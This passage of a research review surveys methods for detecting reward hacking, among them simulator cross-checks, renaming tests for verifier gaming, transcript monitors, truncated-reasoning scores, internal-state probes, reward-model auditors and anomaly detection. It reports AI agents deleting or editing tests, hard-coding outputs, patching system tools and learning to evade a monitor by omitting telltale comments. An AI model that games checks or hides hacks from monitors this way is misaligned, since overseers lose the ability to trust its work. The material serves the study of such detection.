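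Those ten lost successes depended on a simulator bug, but the robot had not necessarily learned to exploit it. Sometimes a can is ejected and lands back in the basket by chance. Evidence of an exploitation pattern would have to include repetition, such as a robot triggering the error increasingly often as training continues.

Zhou and colleagues also kept the limit on for whole episodes and let the robot choose new actions. On one task, success fell from 90% to 50%, even though only two of the 20 original episodes contained an error. They conclude that the permanent limit changed the task. A stress test that made the same change would have misclassified many legitimate successes as exploitation. Shihab and colleagues do not specify whether an agent in their test should repeat its recorded actions or choose new ones. Replaying actions isolates the effect of a brief change, but it prevents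 the agent from responding to a lasting one.

### Moving to another simulator

Researchers can also run the same policy in a different simulator, which can reveal bugs they did not suspect. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained policies for a four-legged robot inside neural networks that predict how the robot moves, then ran them in a conventional physics simulator. Three policies earned returns of 3.79 to 5.13 in the networks Singh had built, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in a network released by other researchers. In the physics simulator, the robot fell over in every episode with the three policies and in 10% of episodes with the other policy.

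The recordings used to train the networks contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of one to learn from. While the policies trained inside the networks, at most 0.2% of episodes ended in a fall. Singh calls this model exploitation, because the policies had found situations where they benefited from the networks' mistakes. A policy from the other researchers fell in only one of 80 episodes in the second simulator, so that simulator was not simply too difficult.

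Without such a comparison, a poor result in a second simulator is weaker evidence of an exploit. In *SimEX* (2026), a programming agent writes tools for controlling a robot in one simulator and then uses them in another. At first the tools rarely worked in the second simulator, but they improved sharply after one trial run and one repair. They had probably been fitted too closely to the details of the first simulator, and someone who tested them only once could have mistaken them for exploits.

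*UniLab* (2026) trains one policy in each of two simulators, runs both policies in both simulators, and measures how each policy's results change when it moves to the other simulator. If both policies do worse in the same simulator, that simulator may just be harder. If each does worse in the simulator it wasn't trained in, the policies probably depend on details of their training simulators. Neither pattern is enough to identify a reward hack, but a recording of the episode may show whether the agent uses an impossible movement.

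### Changes that cannot make the task harder

Logic puzzles allow a cleaner test because researchers can change them without affecting their difficulty. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which trains were eastbound. A real rule might be that eastbound trains have a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and an ordinary checker accepted these lists because they labelled every train correctly.

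The researchers then renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list of train names fails because the old names no longer appear. Brittle skill can't explain the failure, since the model doesn't have to solve the problem again.

Helff and colleagues found these shortcuts in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, both trained through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They found none in the models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest.

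In a separate experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same model. The copy rewarded by the ordinary checker increasingly took shortcuts, while the copy rewarded by the renaming check took almost none. All these results come from one family of puzzles, in which a correct rule must still work after renaming. A robot that has learned its intended task could still fail when the friction of the floor changes, so that failure would not by itself show an exploit.

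## What signals are there when the agent is a language model?

People now give language models jobs such as repairing a program or configuring a server. Few of these jobs allow a test as simple as renaming the trains in a logic puzzle, and Shihab and colleagues' two detectors are also much less useful for them than for games.

### Ordinary scores and endless actions

A programming agent typically earns a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, so a hack that passes gets the same score as an honest solution, as in METR's pass-or-fail tasks. The exploitation pattern detector's rules also behave oddly when the only possible scores are 0 and 1:

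| Share of baseline episodes that pass | Flagged by the MAD band | Flagged by the quartile limits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Every pass | Nothing |
| 60% | Every failure | Nothing |
| 80% | Every failure | Every failure |

Rewarding the share of tests passed would make the scores more varied, but it wouldn't help much, because an honest program can also pass every test.

The objective misalignment detector relies on counting trigrams of actions, which is impractical when a language model can write any command or program. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, but if a language model chooses each *token* (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible trigrams, and legitimate programs will constantly contain new ones. Grouping actions into types such as "edit a file" makes counting feasible, but then deleting a failing test looks the same as repairing the code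 it tests. A second language model could estimate the probability of unfamiliar text much better than trigram counts can. It would still rate many hacks as probable, since a line that returns a hard-coded answer is ordinary code.

### What a monitor can see in a transcript

The most obvious alternative is to have another language model, a *monitor*, read the transcript of the agent's reasoning, commands and results. To test this, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026, *Terminal Wrench*) collected tasks whose automatic checks an agent can fool. They started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, in which agents work by typing commands into a computer. They added a prompt telling the agent to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended, and ran more than 40,000 trials. They then ran more thorough tests on 395 tasks that looked hackable and confirmed that 331 of them were.

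The data set contains 3,632 hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, along with 2,352 legitimate solutions. Bercovich and colleagues sort the hacks into eleven overlapping types, compared with RH-Detect's five. In 2,243 cases the agent's solution passed the tests but contained no real logic, and in 1,071 it fabricated the expected output. In 428 it replaced or patched system tools or standard software.

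GPT-5.4 acted as the monitor and rated how suspicious each transcript was, from 0 to 1. Bercovich and colleagues gave it three versions of each hack:

| Version of the hack | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.97 | 82% | 0.96 |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% | 0.91 |
| Only actions and observations | 0.92 | 44% | 0.82 |

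Removing the reasoning lowers the AUROC by only 0.05 but more than triples the number of missed hacks, from about 640 to about 2,030. AUROC compares hacks with all legitimate runs, whereas the number of hacks missed at a 5% false positive rate depends on the few legitimate runs that look most suspicious.

Suppose 94 of 100 legitimate runs have low ratings and the other six are rated 0.9. If every hack is rated 0.95, the AUROC is 1 and the monitor can catch every hack without a false alarm. If every hack is rated 0.85, the AUROC is still 0.94, because each hack outranks 94 legitimate runs. But any threshold low enough to catch the hacks would also flag the other six legitimate runs, so recall at a 5% false positive rate is zero.

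Recall at a low false positive rate is the more useful figure for someone who reviews the flags. Even a 5% false positive rate may be too high if hacks are rare. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 runs are hacks, the monitor without access to reasoning would catch 44 of them and raise about 495 false alarms.

The comparison also has a flaw. Legitimate runs have the same mean rating, 0.178, in all three tests, so Bercovich and colleagues seem to have rated them only once, with their reasoning intact. A monitor in real use would have to judge legitimate runs without their reasoning too, and might find more of them suspicious.

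Rewriting the reasoning lowered the AUROC most for hacks that resemble honest work. It fell by 0.04 for trivially simple methods that happen to pass, and by 0.03 for solutions that meet the literal specification but violate its intent. A lazy but honest programmer might run the same commands, so the agent's commentary may be the only sign that it knew the solution was inadequate. By contrast, replacing a system tool is suspicious even without an explanation.

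The monitor's AUROC also varied with the agent. Without reasoning, it was 0.88 for hacks by Gemini and 0.95 for hacks by GPT-5.4, which was also the monitor model.

The full-transcript result probably overstates how well monitors work, because the prompt asked for hacks and so the agents could discuss them openly in their reasoning. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also used a monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models rarely flagged the cheating in their reasoning. When researchers asked them about it afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

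A hack does not appear in a transcript if the decisive step happens inside the model. For example, a model might recognise a problem from its training data, recall the answer and write out plausible working.

### How early the reward is available

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, created hacks of this kind by giving models maths problems with the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange seven books. The model wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48 in its reasoning. The product is 96, but the answer in the prompt was 48.

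Their method relies on a hack usually being easier than the real task. A model that already has the answer doesn't need its written reasoning, so it should be able to earn the reward even if someone interrupts it early. The method works as follows:

1. Take a finished piece of reasoning and cut it off at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and so on.
2. At each point, force the model to answer immediately.
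3. Measure the average proxy reward of these early answers. For maths, this is the share of five sampled answers that earn the reward. For code, it is usually the share of tests that one program passes.
4. Plot the reward against the percentage of reasoning used and calculate the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response if the area is larger than the model's average before reinforcement learning.

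Here are two invented responses, both of which earn the full reward in the end:

| Response | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Hacked | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Wang and colleagues call the method TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. It is unrelated to Deshpande and colleagues' data set of the same name.

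They tested three loopholes besides the disguised answers: programming problems with the solution in the prompt, a maths reward that accepted any negative number as correct, and a programming reward that accepted any program containing the word "else". To label the hacks, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or removed the flaw from the reward, then checked whether the model failed.

In one test, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had learned to use leaked answers. The method's F1 score was close to 1 in maths, compared with about 0.7 for a monitor that read the reasoning. In programming it was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for the monitor. The maths monitor relied mostly on logical errors, such as the false multiplication. It did badly when models exploited the rule on negative numbers, because they could reason correctly and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. Early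 answers exposed this hack because they were consistently negative too.

The method can also help people find a loophole they did not know about. Wang and colleagues put the disguised answers in about 25% of the training problems, sorted the responses into two groups by area, and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model identified the ID numbers, but failed to do so when the responses were sorted by the monitor's verdicts instead.

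This signal fails for hacks that need as much written reasoning as the honest solution. An agent that must work out how to replace a system library might not be able to earn the reward until late in its reasoning. A transcript monitor may do better, because the agent has to write more about what it is doing. The signal also fails if there is no reasoning to cut. In the "else" test, the smallest model learned to skip its reasoning, so Wang and colleagues had to leave it out of the comparison.

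Honest work can also look like a hack if the model can solve or guess the answer without writing anything down. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in tests for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra managed maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that would take 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to lower perplexity in the underlying model, so the signal is likely to weaken as models get better at predicting text.

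Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms on easy problems but let more hacks through. Hacks in the baseline also raise the threshold, because they increase the model's average area. Wang and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems that people believe to be free of loopholes to set the threshold.

### Internal states of the agent

Researchers can also look for hacks with probes, which Arghal and colleagues used to recover a model's map of a maze. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal states that Qwen3-8B computes as it writes code. The model had up to three turns to solve each programming problem and could see the results of a visible set of tests. It could edit those tests in only one of the task's two versions. Twelve hidden tests per problem checked whether the program really worked.

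Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts at these problems and gave each two labels. The first marks an attempted exploit, such as tampering with the tests or hard-coding their expected outputs. The second marks a successful exploit, which must also pass the visible tests and fail at least one hidden test:

| What the agent does | Attempted exploit | Successful exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a failing test, passes the rest, fails the hidden tests | Yes | Yes |
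| Deletes a failing test, but another visible test still fails | Yes | No |
| Treats a visible input as a special case, but also passes the hidden tests | Yes | No |
| Repairs the program | No | No |

Jiang and colleagues compared each exploit only with honest attempts at the same problem, so a monitor could not score well just by recognising problems that are easy to hack. The choice of label had a large effect. When the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained to recognise attempted exploits detected them with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.998, while those trained only on successful exploits scored 0.13 to 0.65.

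An AUROC of 0.13 means the monitor usually rates an attempted exploit as less suspicious than honest work. This is probably because most attempts fail. The test data for this version contained 2,478 attempts but only 333 successes. If the training data was similar, a monitor trained on successes learned to score most tampering as innocent. A developer who collects training examples by looking for suspiciously successful runs could easily make the same mistake. The choice of label mattered much less when the agent could not edit the tests.

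One of the HackTrace monitors gives each token a score and averages the eight highest. Unlike perplexity, this does not dilute a few strange steps in a long episode. The best monitor that added no extra run of the language model combined several measures of the internal states with 22 simple features of the finished files:

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge the work | 0.785 |
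| Features of the finished files | 0.985 |
| Eight highest token scores | 0.987 |
| Internal states after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" | 0.993 |
| Internal states and file features combined | 0.997 |

The file features do almost as well as the internal states, which suggests that most of these hacks were not very subtle. When the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of its exploits involved editing them. GPT-5.4, which supplied most of the labels, also looked at the finished files and a comparison of the old and new tests, so the labels and the file features rely on much the same evidence. Internal states were more useful when the tests were read-only, where the file features had an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.997 for the eight highest token scores.

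Internal states were also more reliable signals when Jiang and colleagues used monitors to penalise hacking during training. When the penalty came from a monitor based on word frequencies, the agent learned to hack without the telltale words, mostly by leaving out comments. That monitor's AUROC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 within 240 steps. A HackTrace monitor not used in that training flagged 96% of the same hacks. In other runs, a strong penalty from HackTrace cut the share of passing solutions that were hacks from 82–91% to 1–5%.

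A hack leaves no trace in the agent's internal states if the model processes it the same way as honest work. A model that has learned to put "else" in every program might do so out of habit, with no internal sign that the word is a trick. HackTrace may also miss hacks whose traces differ from those in its training data. Its labels describe only the finished files, so an agent that changed something during a run and then restored it would probably have been labelled honest.

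### Internal states of the reward model

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human comparisons and scores each response. A response can exploit this network by scoring well because it is long or agrees with the user, even if it is wrong. The network computes many internal values before combining them into a score, so an exploit may have the same score as a good response but different internal values.

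Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use this difference to train two opponents. The Hacker is a language model that tries to write responses with high scores. The Auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal values and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward for a response with score R is

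R + λ log A,

minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original style. Log A is zero if the Auditor is certain that the response is genuine, and strongly negative if it suspects an exploit. The Hacker therefore gains by finding exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor then trains on them.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to select exploits. For each prompt, they have one response that people preferred and one that people rejected. They use these to calculate

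S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred response's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. C compares directions in the reward model's internal values. It is 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, G is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. With that G, S is only 0.05 if C is 0.9, but it is 0.45 if C is 0.1, which makes the response a better example of an exploit.

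Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores from the reward model:

| Measure | Mean for genuine responses | Mean for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, judging the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor's probability that the response is genuine | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Across flattery, excessive length and cheating on programming tests, the Auditor had an average AUROC of 0.82. Beigi and colleagues also report that it wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. Those error rates imply an average AUROC of at least 0.88, so the two results must come from different sets of responses. The 0.82 figure is probably safer to rely on.

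An Auditor trained to detect flattery also detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and cheating on programming tests was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. The Auditor may therefore miss a new kind of exploit even if the exploit changes the reward model's internal values, because it has not learned to recognize that change.

Some hacks leave no trace in the reward model's internal values. If the reward model does not detect that a citation is made up, those values may be the same as for a real citation. If ordinary tests decide the reward, as they do for many programming agents, there is no reward model to examine.

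### Unusual activity inside "quirky" models

HackTrace and the Auditor both learn from examples of hacks. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* needs only trusted examples. It records a model's internal activity on trusted inputs and flags activity that is very different. This is the same idea as Shihab and colleagues' limits on scores, applied to thousands of numbers instead of one. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

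d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the new activity, μ is the average for trusted inputs and Σ describes how the values normally vary together. With a single number, this is simply the distance from the mean in standard deviations.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models that they had deliberately trained to behave in two ways. If a prompt contained a name from one group, represented by Alice, the model was supposed to answer correctly. If it contained a name from the other group, represented by Bob, the model was supposed to use a faulty rule. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-type names, then had to separate the two kinds of behaviour on harder questions with new names. These are the average AUROCs across detectors, with the best result in brackets:

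| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Judging sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

No detector worked well for every model and task. On three further tasks, the results for Llama were also close to chance, but Llama had not properly learned the faulty rules, so there was little for the detectors to find. This does not explain the poor results on city populations and sentiment. The population test also had a flaw, because "true" was the right answer to all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. Honest answers to the hard questions may therefore have looked unusual too, although the detectors still worked well on this test with Mistral.

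Trying a different detector might not help much. Several detectors that used the models' internal activity in different ways succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the model affected its answer were more independent but worse overall, and a simple combination of the two kinds brought no improvement.

Anomaly detection misses a hack if the activity behind it resembles the activity behind trusted answers. It can also flag honest work just because it is unfamiliar, as can the detectors that use scores or actions.

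## Why do novel hacks get missed?

A *novel hack* is one of a type that was absent when people designed, trained or tuned a detector. Shihab and colleagues' two detectors need no examples of hacks, so they can catch a novel one, but only if it produces an extreme score or unusual actions. The table gives a known hack for each combination:

| | Unusual actions | Ordinary actions |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme score | Wandering around a frozen level in Qbert | Trading in the same key again and again in Montezuma's Revenge |
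| Ordinary score | Pausing Tetris forever | Holding a robot hand between the camera and an object |

The Qbert hack should trigger both detectors. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained Atari agents by making random changes to a neural network and combining the versions that scored best. One agent found a way to finish the first level without the game moving on to the second. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the platforms blink and the agent moves about "seemingly aimlessly" while its score climbs rapidly. The bug raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

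The hack in Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring rooms and collecting keys, consists of ordinary moves. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a previously undocumented bug in one room. If the player jumps off a rope with a key and touches a certain platform, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can repeat this indefinitely. Climbing and jumping are normal in this game, so only the growing score would look strange. If an agent used the trick just once or twice, its score would probably look ordinary too.

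Pausing Tetris leaves the score unchanged, but the long run of pauses is unusual. The robot hand described in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is the hardest to detect. The agent was trained from human feedback to grasp an object, but it hovered the hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging it. It presumably earned about as much reward as a real grasp would have, and the hand moved much as it would when reaching for something.

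Shihab and colleagues tested their detectors on only one of these four hacks, the one in Tetris, so the other placements are educated guesses. The borders also depend on the baseline and the method. Hacks in the baseline can make an extreme score look ordinary, and averaging or looping can make unusual actions look ordinary.

### Why tuning does not help

Suppose a hack has a return of 103 and a perplexity of 2.05. In the earlier invented examples, honest returns ranged from 90 to 110, and honest perplexities had a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A return threshold low enough to flag the hack would also flag three of the nine honest episodes. A perplexity threshold that catches it would also flag about 31% of honest episodes, if their perplexities follow a bell curve.

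If a type of hack has the same distribution of scores and of perplexities as honest play, any threshold on either number flags hacks and honest play at the same rate. A detector with a 5% false positive rate then catches 5% of the hacks, and its AUROC is 0.5. Checking the two numbers together could help if the hacks combine them in an unusual way, such as a good score with aimless movement. If the same combinations are equally common in honest play, no rule based on these two numbers can separate the two.

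### What a detector can know without the true objective

Other signals, such as an agent's written reasoning, would expose some of these hacks. But without information about the true objective, a detector can only look for behaviour that is unusual or resembles known hacks, so it will miss a new kind of hack that looks like normal behaviour. If the designers could give the detector full information about the true objective, it could catch every hack, but they could then have trained the agent on that objective instead.

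Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a formal version of the first half of this argument. In their model, each situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a reward that may be corrupted. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot could also bake cakes. With invented numbers, two possible worlds look like this:

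| Activity | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In world A the shower reading is false, and in world B the cake reading is false. The robot observes the same rewards in both, so it can't tell which world it is in. Everitt and colleagues pair every possible world with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Whatever earns the most true reward in one world earns the least in the other. They conclude that, if every kind of corruption is possible, no learning method can reduce an agent's worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent.

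The theorem is about agents, but the same construction applies to detectors. A detector that reads only observed rewards and actions receives identical records from the two worlds, so it must classify the robot in the shower the same way in both and will be wrong in one of them.

Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. Real designers usually know more about how the reward could be corrupted. But assuming that only a few situations are corrupt is not enough to ensure good performance either. In one family of environments with at most two corrupt situations, even an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward can do almost as badly as possible, because it settles on the situation that seems best, which may be corrupt.

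### Unusual is not the same as wrong

An extreme score can be legitimate. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, a method that beat the human record of 1.2 million points on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers first had to fix the game software, which registered a reward of minus one million when the score counter rolled over above a million points. Nobody had noticed the bug because no earlier program had scored nearly enough to trigger it. A detector with limits based on earlier programs' scores would have flagged Go-Explore's record as an exploit.

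Mhammedi and Cohan had to distinguish an exploit from a similar but legitimate strategy in the same game. Some of their best players walk back and forth between the first room and the one next to it, waiting for the key to reappear, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. The researchers call this "a feature of the game, not a bug", partly because players must use that key several times to finish some levels. The rope trick relies on the same reappearing key, but they treat it as an exploit because the reward is unintended and the agent stays on the same level forever. Both behaviours are repetitive and raise the score, so telling them apart requires knowing how the game is meant to work.

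Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about AlphaGo's 37th move and a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The robot was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. The researchers place such solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and write that there is no "objective way to distinguish between them".

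### Looking for known hacks

The alternative is to look for hacks that people have already seen. Montezuma's Revenge has another, well-known exploit, in which the player stays in a treasure room and repeatedly collects 1,000 points. Mhammedi and Cohan discard any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. This is cheap and probably accurate, but it is designed for one exploit. When they discovered the rope trick, they had to write a separate rule, which checks two things whenever the agent receives a reward:

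1. It compares a small patch of the screen with stored images to see whether the agent is in the right room.
2. It compares the last four frames to see whether the agent has just jumped off the rope.

If both are true, the search abandons that line of play. Nobody could have written this rule before seeing the bug.

A detector that learns from examples is more flexible, but it can depend heavily on their format. *RH-Detect* trained the small language model Qwen3.5-4B to recognise hacks in free-form answers and agent transcripts. The model's AUROC was 0.997 on new examples of this kind but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, below both chance and the 0.587 it scored before training. Training on multiple-choice questions instead gave an AUROC of 0.999 on those questions and 0.492 on free-form text.

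The format changed along with the type of hack, so these figures do not isolate the effect of novelty. A second experiment used only free-form text and held one of six data sources out of training at a time. Training raised the AUROC on five of the held-out sources, by as much as 0.239, but lowered it by 0.140 on the sixth. Training on known hacks can therefore help a detector recognize unfamiliar ones, but the benefit is unpredictable.

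### Checking needs less information than training

The argument about the true objective leaves out cases where designers can measure that objective, but not cheaply or quickly enough to train on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that a reward equivalent to the true objective always exists in principle but is often too complicated to use. Designers then use a partial measure, though they may still be able to measure the true objective late, at great expense or on a sample of episodes.

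Training an agent usually takes far more measurements than checking a detector. Chrabaszcz and colleagues scored 798 networks in each round of training, so a thousand rounds would take about 800,000 games, more than any group of experts could judge. Shihab and colleagues had experts label 2,156 of their 15,247 episodes, about 14%, and found labeling the rest too expensive. That many labels would be too few to train most agents but enough to show that a detector is missing hacks.

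Having people review a small random sample of episodes can also reveal a hack that no detector flags. If 2% of episodes contain the hack, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% contain it, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000, so this method works poorly for rare hacks. The reviewers must also recognise the hack when they see it, which the human judge of the hovering hand failed to do.

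Automatic measures can also serve as checks. In HackTrace, Jiang and colleagues used hidden tests to help label the agent's programs and did not show the results to the monitors. If a developer trained the agent on those tests, the agent might learn to exploit gaps in them, and the tests would no longer be an independent check.

Everitt and colleagues also show formally why a second source of information helps. Suppose there are two situations, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives corrupted readings. An ordinary agent learns a situation's reward only by being in it. If it observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. Now suppose the agent can learn both rewards from either situation, perhaps from a person's description. If it learns in both situations that the first reward is 0 and the second is 1, those must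 be the true rewards, because otherwise both situations would be giving corrupted readings.

If at most q situations are corrupt, an agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one either from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2q situations. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward. An occasional careful human evaluation can serve as the safe situation. The proof assumes that these evaluations are correct and eventually cover every situation, which is a strong assumption when people evaluate only a sample.

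### What six detectors missed

Shihab and colleagues checked their detectors against the experts' labels and examined 50 missed hacks and 50 false alarms. The results cover all six detectors together:

| Missed hacks | Share | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle specification gaming | 38% | Useful exploration | 42% |
| New types of exploit | 26% | Random variation in reward | 28% |
| Gradual drift | 22% | Poor but honest play | 18% |
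| Other or unexplained | 14% | Other or unexplained | 12% |

The new types were bugs that were specific to one environment and did not fit any of the six categories. They made up 13 of the 50 misses (26%), with a rough 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40% if the sample was random.

Shihab and colleagues do not report how many hacks of new types the detectors caught, so the new types' share of the misses doesn't show how often the detectors miss them. At the reported hacking rate and recall, the detectors would have missed about 84 of 459 hacks, including about 22 of new types. That would be nearly all the new types if they made up 5% of all hacks, but only about a quarter if they made up 20%. The list of misses also leaves out any hack that the experts failed to recognise.

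Making the detectors more sensitive would cause more false alarms. A lower perplexity threshold would catch more new hacks, but it would also flag more useful exploration, like the HalfCheetah agent's backward running.

### A miss just below the threshold

The subtle hacks were missed even though some of the six detectors already had a measure of the true objective. In RecSim-Lite, a simulated recommendation system, for example, the proxy is engagement and the true objective is user satisfaction. The agent gradually shifted towards recommendations that resembled clickbait. The experts recognised this as manipulation, but the divergence between proxy and true reward was 0.24, and the specification gaming detector raises a flag only above 0.30.

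The correlation between the two rewards was still 0.76, so this is another hack that left the correlation positive. The proxy optimisation detector triggers only when the correlation drops by more than 0.5. Even from a perfect correlation of 1, the drop would have been only 0.24.

The two detectors that don't use the true objective had few signs of this hack to detect, because recommending an item is an ordinary action in a recommendation system and a gradual rise in engagement looks like normal learning. For these detectors, the hack is probably the same kind of case as the hovering hand.

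However, the specification gaming detector would have caught the agent with a threshold of 0.20. When Shihab and colleagues varied this threshold between 0.2 and 0.4, the F1 score changed by no more than 0.03, so the extra false alarms might have been tolerable. For gradual drift, they suggest thresholds that follow the baseline over a longer period. Neither change would help detect a bug that affects none of the measurements.

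### Episodes that only one or two detectors flagged

Experts did not label the other 13,091 episodes. Shihab and colleagues counted one of these as a hack only if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. In 18.3% of them, or about 2,400, only one or two detectors did. The researchers reviewed 50 of these episodes by hand:

- **Mixed behaviours (44%)** combined several types of hack.
- **Behaviours outside the six categories (32%)** included agents in competitive games that lost early on purpose to mislead opponents who were trying to predict them.
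- **Noise (24%)** involved no hacking at all.

A detector that scores each episode separately would have particular trouble with the agents that lost on purpose, because losing may benefit them only in a later game, where a win looks like ordinary good play.

Shihab and colleagues conclude that partly flagged episodes need either a higher threshold or human review. Their own figures support review, because a higher threshold would discard flags that are almost as reliable as those of the full system. If 24% of the sample was noise, 76% of these flags were correct, compared with the full system's precision of 78.4%.

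If the sample is typical, the rule of three would have missed about 1,800 hacks, or 14% of the episodes without expert labels. That is high compared with the 21.3% of labelled episodes in which the experts found hacks. The sample may be unrepresentative, or the reviewers may have used a looser definition of hacking.

### Moving to another environment

A detector may also struggle with a familiar type of hack in an unfamiliar environment. Shihab and colleagues trained their detectors on one group of environments and tested them on another without further adjustment. These are the F1 scores, and the diagonal shows detectors that stayed within one group:

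| Tested on | Trained on Atari | Trained on MuJoCo | Trained on GridWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| MuJoCo | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| GridWorld | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The transferred detectors scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower than detectors trained on the group they were tested on. The largest drop was from MuJoCo to Atari, which have very different actions and scoring.

The exploitation pattern detector did worst, with a loss of 22%. Its limits define the normal range of scores in one environment and don't apply to others. Even among Atari games, a perfect score in Pong is 21, while a good player of Montezuma's Revenge can pass a million. A limit copied from one game to the other would flag either everything or nothing. A loss of only 22% suggests that Shihab and colleagues rescaled the scores or recalculated the limits, although they don't mention it.

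No separate figure is reported for the objective misalignment detector. Its trigram counts probably cannot transfer, since a joystick movement in Atari has no equivalent among the forces on a simulated robot's joints.

The specification gaming and proxy optimisation detectors transferred best, with losses of 8% to 12%. Both compare the proxy reward with the true objective, and a growing gap means much the same thing in any environment. But to use them in a new environment, someone has to define and measure that environment's true objective.

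Even in a familiar environment, an agent trained against a detector may learn to avoid triggering it.

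## How strong is the evidence for these two detectors?

Almost all the evidence for the two detectors comes from the team that built them. Shihab and colleagues trained agents in 15 environments: five Atari games, four simulated robots in MuJoCo, three grid worlds and three environments designed to provoke hacking. They used five training algorithms in each environment and ran each of the 75 pairings with ten random seeds. They collected 15,247 episodes, and three experts labelled 2,156 of them.

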